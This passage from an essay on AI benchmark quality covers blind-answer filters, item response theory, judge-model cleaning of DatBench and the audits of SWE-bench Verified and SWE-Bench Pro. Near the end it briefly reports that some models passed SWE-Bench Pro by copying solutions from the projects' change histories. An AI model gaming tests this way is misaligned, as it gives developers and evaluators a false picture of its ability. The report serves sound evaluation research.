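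Filtering can still improve a comparison. Suppose one model reads the colour correctly in 60% of the pictures and says "white" in the rest. It scores 96% on all 100 photographs and 60% on the ten unusual ones. A second model reads 80% correctly and names a wrong colour in the rest, so it scores 80% on both sets. Filtering therefore puts the second model first, which is the right order if the aim is to measure sight. But a test made up only of unusually coloured toilets may not measure what its users care about, depending on the target population.

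Filtering also creates a new pattern, because "white" is now always wrong. A model that has learned to avoid the obvious answer scores higher even if it is no better at interpreting images.

### Pairs of pictures

An older remedy, used by VQA-v2 in 2017, keeps guessable questions but pairs each with two similar images that have different answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both, so it can get only one right. Each item can still be guessed on its own, but the pair tests whether the model used the image.

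DatBench's filter works against this design. When all the blind models give the same answer to a pair's question, the filter removes the picture for which that answer is correct and leaves its partner. When they disagree, it can remove both. The filter must have removed at least 152,782 of VQA-v2's 214,354 items (71%), since the other two datasets in the general category hold only 6,059 items between them. That is more than any one blind model could have got right if the dataset consisted entirely of such pairs. To the extent that the items are paired, the filter must have removed both halves of many pairs because different models gave different answers.

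A builder who has paired versions of a question can score each pair together instead. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with plots of labelled points. One question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. The two plots are identical except that this point is at x = −1 in the first and x = 6 in the second. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that gives the same answer regardless of the plot therefore scores zero, and the builder needs no filter or threshold.

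Ye and colleagues generate the plots with a program, so making a second version takes almost no effort. Finding a second photograph that differs from the first in only one fact is much harder, and few of the datasets in a typical pool include such pairs.

### Measuring the shortcut instead of deleting it

An alternative to removing items is to publish two scores, one with the image and one without. This avoids having to decide which items to cut and shows readers how much the image contributed to a model's score. It works best when the score without the image is near zero, as in the benchmark by Singla and colleagues.

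A small gap between scores with and without the image can mean that models answer from the text or that they interpret images poorly. Joshi and colleagues report an average gap of 13.0 points for mathematics and 14.9 for spatial reasoning, and they conclude that both rely heavily on patterns in the text. That is plausible for mathematics. But on the original spatial items, many of the panel models score only 12% to 17% even with the image, so a gap of nearly 15 points means they could have answered very few items correctly without it. The spatial gap is probably small because the models interpret images poorly.

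Dividing the blind score by the sighted one corrects for this, but it still counts lucky guesses in both. Ye and colleagues subtract them first:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}}-c}{a_{\text{image}}-c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from random guessing among the options. The result is the share of above-chance performance that remains without the image. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the blind score was 0.83 of the sighted one on BLINK and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems. After the correction, the values were 0.27 and 0.66. BLINK therefore depends on its images far more than this part of MathVerse does, although the uncorrected values were nearly equal.

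The correction is unreliable when sighted accuracy is near chance, because both differences are then small and a few items either way can change their ratio a lot. These four numbers imply that the model's sighted accuracy on BLINK was only about 1.3 times the chance level. Ye and colleagues also set $c$ to zero for free-form answers, which is too low for questions whose answer is nearly always yes, no or a small number.

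These measures describe a benchmark as a whole. If most of its questions can be answered without the input, readers can see the problem from a published ratio, but models with better language components will still score higher.

### Training a blind model on the test

The blind filter also has the opposite weakness, because it misses patterns that models have not yet learned. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish between answers that a model knows from its general training and regularities in one benchmark. Their main example is VSI-Bench, which uses templates to generate questions about videos of indoor scenes. The answer to more than half of its counting questions is 2. CV-Bench, also built from templates, has questions about which of two objects is closer, and books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention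 them.

A model that has never seen the test has not learned these patterns. To find them, Brown and colleagues split the test into five parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers of four parts, and scored it on the fifth. They repeated this until every question had a score from a model that had not trained on it. They then compared the result with the same model's blind score before training.

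The blind score rose from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench. It did not rise on the multiple-choice questions of MMMU, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of them correctly without the image. Blind success on MMMU seems to come from knowledge, so a panel vote can detect it. A vote by untrained models would miss much of the blind success on VSI-Bench, because it comes from patterns specific to that benchmark.

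Before training, the text-only model scored close to guessing on both MMStar (24.2) and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5). Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

A model can learn to answer questions without the input even if its developer doesn't cheat. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions from the VSI-Bench templates, about different scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

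They then pruned VSI-Bench with hand-written rules, which removed 2,768 of its 5,130 questions. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 and its sighted score from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between them grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. Joshi and colleagues report no such comparison for their blind filter, so it is hard to say how much of any change in scores comes from which questions were removed and how much from having fewer.

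Pruning can only help if the benchmark contains a pattern to remove. When Brown and colleagues removed the 100 MMMU questions on which training had helped most, the gap went from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range that random removals produced.

Their rules have the same side effect as the blind vote. One rule drops questions about objects close to the average size for their kind, which leaves questions about unusually large or small ones. The rules also removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues warn that pruning can create new patterns in the answers, but did not rerun their test on the pruned version. They released it as a separate benchmark instead of a replacement because it has only 2,362 questions and a different mix of question types.

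A second, simpler detector picked largely different questions for removal. The total score from such a test is good evidence that a benchmark has a problem, but weaker evidence against any single item.

### Statistical models of single items

Two recent methods are meant to estimate how much each item depends on combining the picture with the text. Both build on item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

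Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, present each item in four forms: with picture and text, with the picture only, with the text only, and with neither. Their method, M3IRT, splits a model's ability into matching parts. In its simplest version the ability that a model brings to an item is

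$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + s_{\text{image}}\,\theta_{\text{image}} + s_{\text{text}}\,\theta_{\text{text}} + s_{\text{image}}s_{\text{text}}\,\theta_{\text{cross}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 if that input is present and 0 if it is missing. The last term counts only when both are there. Each item gets a similar set of numbers. The most useful one is the item's "cross-modal difficulty", a confusing name, because it measures how much easier the item becomes when the model has both inputs, beyond what each contributes alone. A question that models answer equally well from its text gets a low value.

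This method takes into account which models succeeded and whether the picture helped, whereas DatBench's vote counts only correct answers given without the picture. The method needs up to four times as many runs as the vote.

To test M3IRT, Uebayashi and colleagues made a pool in which half of the items were deliberately spoiled by swapping pictures or texts between questions. They used the answers of 24 models to select good items. When they kept half of the MMMU pool, 24% of the kept items were still bad, compared with the 50% that random selection would give. For MathVista, M3IRT needed 30% of the pool to reach a rank correlation of 0.9 with the original ranking, and random selection did about as well at that size. Swapped items are also an easy target, because a question with the wrong picture is usually more obviously broken than one a model can guess without the picture.

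A comparison with human answers gave little support for M3IRT's estimates. Nine crowd workers answered 200 questions from each benchmark with the picture, the text or both. On SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding, the workers' benefit from having both correlated at 0.35 with M3IRT's estimate. The correlation was 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista. Even with both the picture and the text, the workers answered only 41% of the MMMU questions and 23% of the MathVista questions correctly, so the poor agreement on those two may be due as much to the workers' mistakes as to the method.

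Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, ran a better-controlled check. They first kept only questions that people could answer when given both the picture and the text. Annotators then sorted 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks by whether a person needs the picture, the text, either one, or both to answer them. A question about the capital of Wyoming with Wyoming marked on a map belongs to the "either" group, because the text and the map each identify the state.

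The paper's own method, SRCoD, combines the models' answers with an estimate, made from the item itself, of how the information about the correct answer is divided between picture and text. It gives the estimate more weight when it is clear-cut. This should help when the panel of models is poor at reading some kind of picture. Models that cannot read a graph, for example, will fail with or without it, so their answers are weak evidence of whether the question needs it.

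SRCoD agreed with the human labels on 61% of items, M3IRT on 56%, and a simple comparison of the models' correct answers across the four conditions on 42%. Random labels would agree on 25%. Of the methods tested, the simple comparison is the most similar to DatBench's vote, so the statistical models seem to be an improvement. But even SRCoD misclassifies 39% of items, which makes it too unreliable for deleting items automatically, though its results could be used to choose which items a person checks first.

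### Questions with several pictures

A model may be able to answer a multi-image question from one picture and ignore the rest. Hiding all the pictures does not reveal this, because the model still needs that one. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ASTERISM*, looked for such questions among 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 public benchmarks and found that one picture was enough for 21.2% of them and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%.

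Their first filter requires much stronger evidence than DatBench's. It removes an item only if four models from different families all answer correctly from a single picture, under every rotation of the options. Random guessing would almost never pass this test. The filter removed only 545 items. Two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, then independently examined each remaining item and identified the single picture that was enough to answer it, if there was one. A person settled disagreements between the two models. On a sample of 1,000 items, human reviewers agreed with the final verdict 82.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other.

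Cho and colleagues checked the result by comparing the accuracy of 23 other models with no pictures visible, one visible and all visible. For the typical model, showing one picture gave 78% of the improvement from showing all of them on removed items, and 18% on kept items. This is good evidence that the audit separated two different kinds of question, because the 23 models did not affect the two auditors' final verdicts.

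An item that needs only one picture is not always faulty. In some items, the task is to find the one page of a long document that contains the answer. Giving a model that page removes the hard part of the task, so Cho and colleagues do not count these items as shortcuts. DatBench's rule has no comparable exception because it depends only on whether models answered correctly, not on the item's purpose.

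They also kept some of the picture sets by writing new questions for them. Claude Fable 5 wrote options that each combine evidence from different pictures, and the second model checked that exactly one was correct. Reviewers who had not seen the answer key got 94% of the 1,406 new questions right and judged that 98% needed more than one picture. Rewriting was much less reliable for Singla and colleagues, who had a model write questions from an image alone to keep clues out of the text. Human reviewers had to correct the answers to 231 of the 540 questions.

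## Removing wrong and ambiguous items

An item that depends entirely on its picture can still be a bad test question if its answer key is wrong, its wording is ambiguous, or its picture is too poor to show the answer. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) collected items from older benchmarks on which models already score highly.

In one arithmetic problem, a person has 14 bags of cookies, and the solver must work out how many bags of cookies there are. The answer key is 2. A model that answers 14 loses the point, and a model can only get it by making the same mistake as the annotator. Suppose that models A and B would answer shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the items correctly if every key were right, that a share $w$ of the keys are wrong, and that a model's mistake on such an item matches the wrong key with probability $m$. The expected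 difference between their scores is then

$$(p_A-p_B)(1-w-wm)$$

With 5% wrong keys and $m = 0.5$, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 9.25, which hardly matters. Wrong keys do more harm near the top of the scale. A model that is right 99% of the time makes a third as many mistakes as one that is right 97% of the time, but on this test their measured error rates would be 5.9% and 7.8%. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and second on a version with the faulty questions corrected or removed.

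An ambiguous question has more than one defensible answer. One GSM8K problem starts with ten stalls of cows and ends with twenty, so a solver has to guess which number to use. If models pick a reading roughly at random, the item only adds noise, but it adds bias if one family of models tends to read questions the way the annotator did.

Some items can't be answered from the input provided. One VQA-v2 item is about whether a baby is wearing socks, but the photograph doesn't show this. A model gets no credit for replying that it's impossible to tell, so the item rewards guessing. Text items can have the same fault, as in an MMLU question about a curve that refers to missing equations.

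### How DatBench finds faulty items

A pool of 470,000 items is too large to read by hand. *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* describes a two-stage procedure instead. Joshi and colleagues first flagged every item that all the panel models had answered incorrectly. The counts in the paper's appendix put this at 20,408 items, or about 4% of the pool. GPT-5.2 then judged each flagged item using the picture, the question and the reference answer.

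The judge received the reference answer because checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, so a model may be able to spot a wrong reference answer to a question it could not have solved. The judge marked yes or no for whether the item needs a higher resolution, whether the reference answer is wrong, and whether the question is ambiguous. An item was removed if any of the three was marked "yes".

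| Dataset | Items | Flagged | Removed | Share of dataset removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME-RealWorld, video monitoring | 2,694 | 1,555 | 1,342 | 49.8% |
| MME-RealWorld, autonomous driving | 5,004 | 2,560 | 2,198 | 43.9% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 855 | 420 | 24.3% |
| ChartQAPro | 1,948 | 693 | 335 | 17.2% |
| OCR-VQA | 100,424 | 6,068 | 5,531 | 5.5% |
| VQA-v2 | 214,354 | 2,297 | 1,585 | 0.7% |

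The judge removed 13,981 of 460,325 items from the pool, or 3.04%. Those figures exclude OCRBench v2, a text-recognition set of 10,000 items, from which the judge removed another 533. The removal rate for all spatial reasoning items was 42.07%, which the paper's introduction wrongly gives as the rate for the autonomous-driving items.

The judge removed 71% of the flagged items overall, but 91% of those from OCR-VQA and only 49% of those from MMMU-Pro. This difference is plausible, since at least one of 27 models should be able to answer a question about the author on a book cover unless something is wrong with the question, while all of them can fail a university exam question just because it is hard.

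The judge's reasons are harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues report that the judge marked 92% of the removed spatial items as ambiguous, 74% as wrongly labelled and 50% as too coarse, yet they attribute the losses in spatial reasoning mainly to low resolution. The judge therefore gave at least two reasons for most of these items. A blurred street sign could easily get all three, so the reasons are a poor guide to which fault an item has and whether anyone could repair it.

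### Wrong keys that escape review

If even one of the 27 models happens to give the wrong answer that is in the key, the judge never looks at the item. Suppose each model does this with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. The share of wrongly keyed items that escape is then

$$1-0.9^{27} = 94\%$$

At 1% per model, 24% would still escape. Models tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these figures. If all 27 always gave the same answer, only 10% would escape at a rate of 10% per model. But 10% per model isn't pessimistic, because annotators often go wrong on questions where the wrong answer is tempting, and it may tempt models too.

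The wrongly keyed items that the filter misses also distort the panel's ranking more than the ones it catches, which lower every panel model's score equally. On a missed item, models that agree with the wrong key score higher than models that answered correctly.

This procedure could be missing many bad items in VQA-v2. The panel failed unanimously on only 1.1% of the items, so the filter could not have removed more than that, however strict the judge. Vendrow and colleagues drew 600 VQA-v2 questions at random and rejected 352 of them, or 59%. Their standard was much stricter. They wanted a test on which a perfect model would score 100%, so they dropped any question with several plausible answers, whereas VQA-v2's usual scoring tolerates some disagreement among the several people who answered each question. Even so, the gap between 59% and the filter's 0.7% is too large for the difference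 in standards alone to explain.

### Sound items that the judge rejects

The judge can also discard a question that is valid but hard, a risk that Joshi and colleagues accepted on purpose. In their instructions, they tell the judge to mark an item as invalid when in doubt, and state a preference for "discarding a valid hard example" over keeping a bad one. They also tell the judge that no state-of-the-art model could answer the question, although every model on the panel had at most 10 billion parameters. Both statements encourage the judge to reject items.

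Showing the judge the reference answer may cause the opposite error, because a judge told that a wrong answer is correct may accept it. A builder could avoid this by having the judge answer the question before seeing the reference answer. Joshi and colleagues don't report comparing the judge's verdicts with those of human reviewers, so the rate of either error is unknown.

The judge reviews only the hardest items, so its wrong rejections always fall on them. Suppose that, on MMMU-Pro, the judge caught every faulty item but also rejected one sound item in five. Of the 855 flagged items, 544 would then be sound, and the judge would have rejected 109 of them. Losing 109 of 1,730 items has little effect on the standard error, but no small model can answer these items. A builder needs such items to tell stronger models apart, because scores reach the test's ceiling sooner without them.

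The last selection step would otherwise have dropped all such questions, so DatBench reserves up to a fifth of each subset in the smaller release for those the judge accepted.

In practice the reserve can be much smaller than a fifth. Panel models score zero on reserved items by definition, and one of them scores 92.6% on the counting subset, so at most 7.4% of that subset can be reserved. This leaves a stronger model little room to improve on counting. There were few candidates for the reserve, because the judge's review left only 311 counting items and 205 items about text in natural scenes that every model had failed, compared with 1,042 in mathematics and logic.

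### Other ways to find faults

The most direct method is for experts to read a random sample of items, which finds faults whether or not they lead models to answer wrongly. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. This produced MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 questions with a label for each error. The experts first decided whether the question and its options were clear. If so, they checked whether exactly one answer was correct and whether it matched the key, looking up the original source where they could.

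Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error. The errors are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57 of the 100 sampled questions were faulty, and 33 of them had a wrong answer key, perhaps because of a mistake in copying answers from a textbook.

Experts don't always agree on what counts as an error. Gema and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for whether a question had an error at all was 1.0 in formal logic, where one can prove the answer, but 0.64 in human sexuality.

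The paper also reports large changes in ranking after cleaning, which are less convincing. Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th to first in virology, but the old rank comes from a longer leaderboard and the new one from a comparison of ten models. Only 43 clean virology questions were left, and the ten models' accuracies on them ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, a difference of three questions. In human sexuality, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.43 on the clean questions. Removing faulty questions could cause that drop only if they made up at least 84% of the total. The share was lower even in virology, the subject with the most faulty questions, so the two scores probably come from different runs.

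A filter that flags the questions models get wrong will miss faulty questions that models answer in line with the key. In professional law, models did about as well on the faulty items as on the clean ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the answers. Another possible explanation is that many law questions don't state which country's law applies. The experts counted this as a flaw, but a model that assumes American law will usually choose the answer in the key.

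Reading every item takes a lot of work, so most builders use models to select which ones a person should check. Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and inspected it by hand if at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. This rule is almost the opposite of DatBench's, and it misses a wrong key only if every model's answer matches it. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their error counts as a lower bound.

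*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can count and compare things across very long texts. Its synthetic part strings together short labelled examples from ten older datasets. Bertsch and colleagues dropped every example that both GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick had labelled incorrectly, and nobody reviewed the result. This removed between 0% and 0.635% of each dataset. They report that many of the removed examples were clearly mislabelled and that the rest were generally hard cases.

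The table compares the three rules under the simple assumptions that each model has a 90% chance of answering a sound item correctly and a 10% chance of matching a wrong key, and that the models' answers are independent.

| An item is flagged if | Wrong keys that escape | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| all of 27 models fail it | 94% | practically none |
| both of 2 models fail it | 19% | 1% |
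| at least 1 of 5 models fails it | practically none | 41% |

The last rule finds nearly all the wrong and ambiguous items, but it would also send 41% of the sound ones to a reviewer. It is practical when the models are very accurate and the test is small, as in the subsets of a few hundred questions that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned. On DatBench's pool, where the panel models often score below 60%, it would flag most items.

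The two-model rule suits Oolong because the benchmark is meant to measure how well models combine many easy decisions. Hard examples interfere with that measurement even when their labels are right, so losing them does little harm. A wrong label can spoil many answers, because 25 questions share each long text. Numerical answers lose a quarter of their remaining credit for each unit of error, so a model that counts perfectly gets 56% of the credit if two labels are wrong in the same direction. A builder who wants to measure the hard decisions themselves should review the items this rule flags before deleting them.

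Statistical screens use the pattern of right and wrong answers across models. If one overall score describes a model well, models that do better on the other items should be more likely to get any given item right. Truong and colleagues rank items by how badly they break this expectation, have a language model write a short assessment of each of the worst, and then pass these to experts. In their best result across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions were flawed. Checking questions at random would find far fewer flaws. On GSM8K, for example, 88 of 997 questions were invalid, so a random check would find a flaw about 9% of the time.

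They also found that no single statistic caught all of the invalid GSM8K questions, and that each found most of its faults early and few after that. A sound item can also look suspicious if it tests a different skill from the rest of the benchmark. The screen can't assess an item that every model fails, because the results don't vary and so can't correlate with anything. DatBench's first stage examines only those items, so a builder with the resources for both methods should use both.

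In 2024, models could not reliably find faulty items on their own. Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four models that Gema and colleagues tried, found 83% of the faulty MMLU questions when given passages from Wikipedia, but its scores imply that only about one in six of the questions it flagged was faulty. Current models are much better at this, as OpenAI's 2026 audits of coding benchmarks show.

### When to repair an item instead

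A wrong answer key is the easiest fault to repair, provided that someone can establish the right answer. Repair is worth doing mainly where items are scarce. VQA-v2 is large enough that the 1,585 items DatBench dropped from it don't need repairing. In virology, deleting all the faulty questions leaves 43 of 100, while correcting the 33 wrong keys and deleting only the other faulty questions would leave 76. For a model with 90% accuracy, that would lower the standard error from 4.6 points to 3.4. Repair also keeps the range of topics and difficulty closer to the original.

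Badly written questions are more common than wrong keys. Of the 3,062 questions in the 14 text benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues revised, they corrected the keys of 26 and deleted 310 that were badly written. They judged that many of the deleted questions had no simple fix. If a question leaves out the equations of a curve, for example, restoring them means writing a new problem. Ambiguity is sometimes easier to fix. In the reading-comprehension sets, they kept questions with several right answers by adding to the list of accepted answers by hand.

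Some of DatBench's spatial items may also be repairable. Vision models often shrink large pictures, such as those in MME-RealWorld, before processing them, so an item that the judge marked as needing a higher resolution may be answerable from the original file. A builder short of spatial items could check a sample by eye and crop the pictures to the relevant area if the detail is there. The judge removed so many spatial items that repairing even a modest share of them would help.

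Repairing items has risks too. If the judge model supplies the new keys, its mistakes will become the reference answers, and models will score higher by agreeing with it. A second source should therefore confirm each correction. Changing items also creates versions of a benchmark that look the same to outsiders. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about a 500-task coding benchmark, reports that some tasks failed to run on particular computers. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, and later repaired the rest and used all 500. Epoch AI drops 16 tasks and has amended the test list of one other. The effect is probably small in this case, since leaving out those tasks changes GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

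Educational testing has a long-standing routine for dealing with wrong and ambiguous questions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how test developers have people review each question, try it out on a representative sample of test takers, and then revise or replace faulty questions before the test counts. They also monitor the statistics of reused questions, since a sudden change can mean that a question has leaked. AI benchmark builders usually stop checking questions once the benchmark is released.

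### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how faults can survive even a careful human review. It is a subset of SWE-bench, which takes problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given a report and the project's code and has to write a fix. Hidden tests serve as the answer key for checking that fix.

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping 500. Three engineers reviewed each problem independently, and Epoch AI reports that 93 developers took part. Epoch AI later estimated the remaining error rate at 5–10%, and Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, called the benchmark one of the best public tests of coding agents.

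In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had selected the 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4%), which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, so the true rate for the whole benchmark may be higher.

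In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One of these tasks is to make a tool read Python type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution with any other function name fails. In 26 more, the tests checked for behaviour outside the task. One of these came from a code change that fixed three separate problems. The task description covered only one, so models that fixed it correctly still failed the tests for the other two.

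Three reviewers could easily miss this because tests written for one particular fix look reasonable next to that fix, and the trouble only appears when someone solves the problem differently. Failed attempts by strong models provide such solutions. Faults also become easier to find as models improve, because they cause a growing share of failures. If a model fails all 82 faulty problems and solves 30% of the benchmark, faults account for 23% of its failures. If it solves 75%, the share is 66%. An audit that was adequate when models were weak therefore needs repeating once they are strong.

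The faulty problems also began to measure memorization. When the tests reject ordinary correct solutions, the models most likely to pass are those that have memorized the original one. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't call for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter had appeared in a particular version of the software, so it had evidently learned about the change in training. The 31 problems account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best published score over the previous six months.

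OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so it could not find the opposite fault, where tests accept a wrong solution. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects to review solutions that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject working code for its style, so not every rejection is evidence of a faulty test.

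OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, and then audited it too, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and searching the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task.

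The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. They disagreed most about tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. So agents can now do much of the work that 2024 models couldn't, though they seem worse than the engineers at noticing when a test is too lenient. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an independent audit of the full set found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

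OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. According to the engineers' verdicts, 24.7% of the tasks were broken in ways other than lenient tests. If those tasks were all impossible, no model could honestly score above about 75%, but the best models had reached 80.3%. Either some of the broken tasks were solvable, or models were passing them by other means. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives some evidence for the second explanation. It mentions that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after catching some models copying solutions from the projects' own change histories.

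## Selecting the items that best separate models

At least 200,000 of DatBench's items remain after the blind filter and the judge, far too many for a test that developers want to run repeatedly while they train a model. Joshi and colleagues shortened the test by keeping the items that best separate the stronger models on their panel from the weaker ones. Unlike random sampling, this selection can change what the test measures. DatBench-Full is the suite before the selection and DatBench is the suite after it, so comparing the two isolates its effect.

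### The point-biserial correlation

Joshi and colleagues rate each item by its *point-biserial correlation*. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the models' right-or-wrong results on one item and their overall scores. If a share $p$ of the models answer the item correctly, it is

$$r_{pb} = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Here $M_1$ is the mean overall score of the models that got the item right, $M_0$ is the mean for those that got it wrong, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores.

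Suppose five models score 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, with a standard deviation of 20. If only the top two solve an item, $M_1$ is 70, $M_0$ is 36.7 and the correlation is 0.82. If only the models at 20 and 50 solve it, $M_1$ is 35, $M_0$ is 60 and the correlation is −0.61. The correlation is undefined for an item that every model solves or that no model solves.

The correlation also depends on how hard the item is. If the scores of 27 models follow a bell curve, an item that exactly the top half solve has a correlation of about 0.8, while an item that only the best model solves has a correlation of about 0.4. Selecting the items with the highest correlations therefore favours items of medium difficulty.

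A negative value means that the weaker models did better. The answer key may be wrong. Joshi and colleagues also suggest other possible causes, including misleading clues in the text, sensitivity to prompt wording, and test questions that leaked into some models' training data. A sound item can also have a negative value if it needs a skill that the generally stronger models lack. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (Cardoso, Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports that designers of educational tests usually discard items on which success becomes less likely as ability rises.

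With 27 models, an item's correlation can easily be negative by chance. For an item unrelated to ability, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, even if the models' answers are independent. An item with a true correlation of 0.1 would have a negative measured correlation about 30% of the time.

### What 90% of the discrimination means

Joshi and colleagues sort the items from the highest correlation to the lowest and define a set's "total discriminative power" as the sum of its correlations. The best 40% of document items supply about 90% of the total, compared with the 40% that a random selection of the same size would supply. The running total peaks above 100% when about three quarters of the items are included, because the remaining items have negative correlations and reduce the sum.

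This result cannot show that the selected test ranks models more accurately, because the calculation uses no outside measure of ability. If you add up numbers from highest to lowest, the running total is always at least as high as it would be in a random order, whatever the numbers measure. The curve does show how uneven the items are. The best 40% have an average correlation more than 13 times that of the rest.

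Joshi and colleagues reject the usual goal for a shortened benchmark, preserving the full benchmark's ranking of models, as too easy. Even a poor set of items will put most of the panel's large models above most of its small ones. Rank correlation with the full benchmark soon nears its maximum for both random and selected subsets, so it can't show which subset is better. They add that a subset chosen to reproduce one panel's ranking may not work for other models.

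The DatBench paper is right that rank correlation is too coarse for such a mixed panel. But its own measure also comes from the panel's answers, so it has the same problem with models outside the panel. The order of similar models also changes between the full set and the selected one. On general questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B leads Qwen3-VL-4B by 2.7 points on DatBench-Full and trails it by 3.1 on DatBench. With nearly 60,000 items in the fuller set, that 2.7-point lead is about nine standard errors. The swap would hardly change a rank correlation across 27 models, but it would matter to a developer choosing between those two.

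### Item response theory

The idea that items differ in discrimination comes from item response theory, which also underlies the methods for measuring how much an item depends on its picture. In its two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A model's ability is $\theta$. An item's difficulty $b$ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and its discrimination $a$ sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around $b$. If $a = 2$, a model half a unit below the difficulty has a 27% chance and one half a unit above it has a 73% chance. If $a = 0.5$, the chances are 44% and 56%. A three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success to account for lucky guesses.

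An item's information, which measures how much it helps to pin down a model's ability, is $a^2P(1-P)$. The steep item carries 16 times as much information as the flat one for a model whose ability equals the items' difficulty. But for a model three units above that difficulty, the flat item carries nearly four times as much, because the stronger model almost never fails the steep item. The best item therefore depends on the model's ability, which a point-biserial correlation doesn't show because it gives each item a single value for the whole panel.

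Joshi and colleagues did not fit such a model because, they argue, stable estimates need results from hundreds of diverse AI models and they had 27. That is a fair reason, but the shortage also affects the simpler statistic they used, which has no settings to tune but is still calculated from only 27 right-or-wrong results per item. Larger panels don't remove every difficulty either. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data that these methods were developed for. There are fewer test takers and far more items, and the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered.

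Researchers were using item response theory to shorten benchmarks before DatBench. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) wanted a short test that reproduces the score on the long one. They grouped items with similar statistical profiles, kept one typical item from each group, and weighted it by the group's size. With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 questions, their best method estimated recently released models' accuracy on the full benchmark to within 1.9 points on average. For a model with 65% accuracy, a random sample of 100 would be off by about 4 points. They warn that when items are grouped only by which models got them right, the patterns may not hold for a new model, such as one specialised in a single field.

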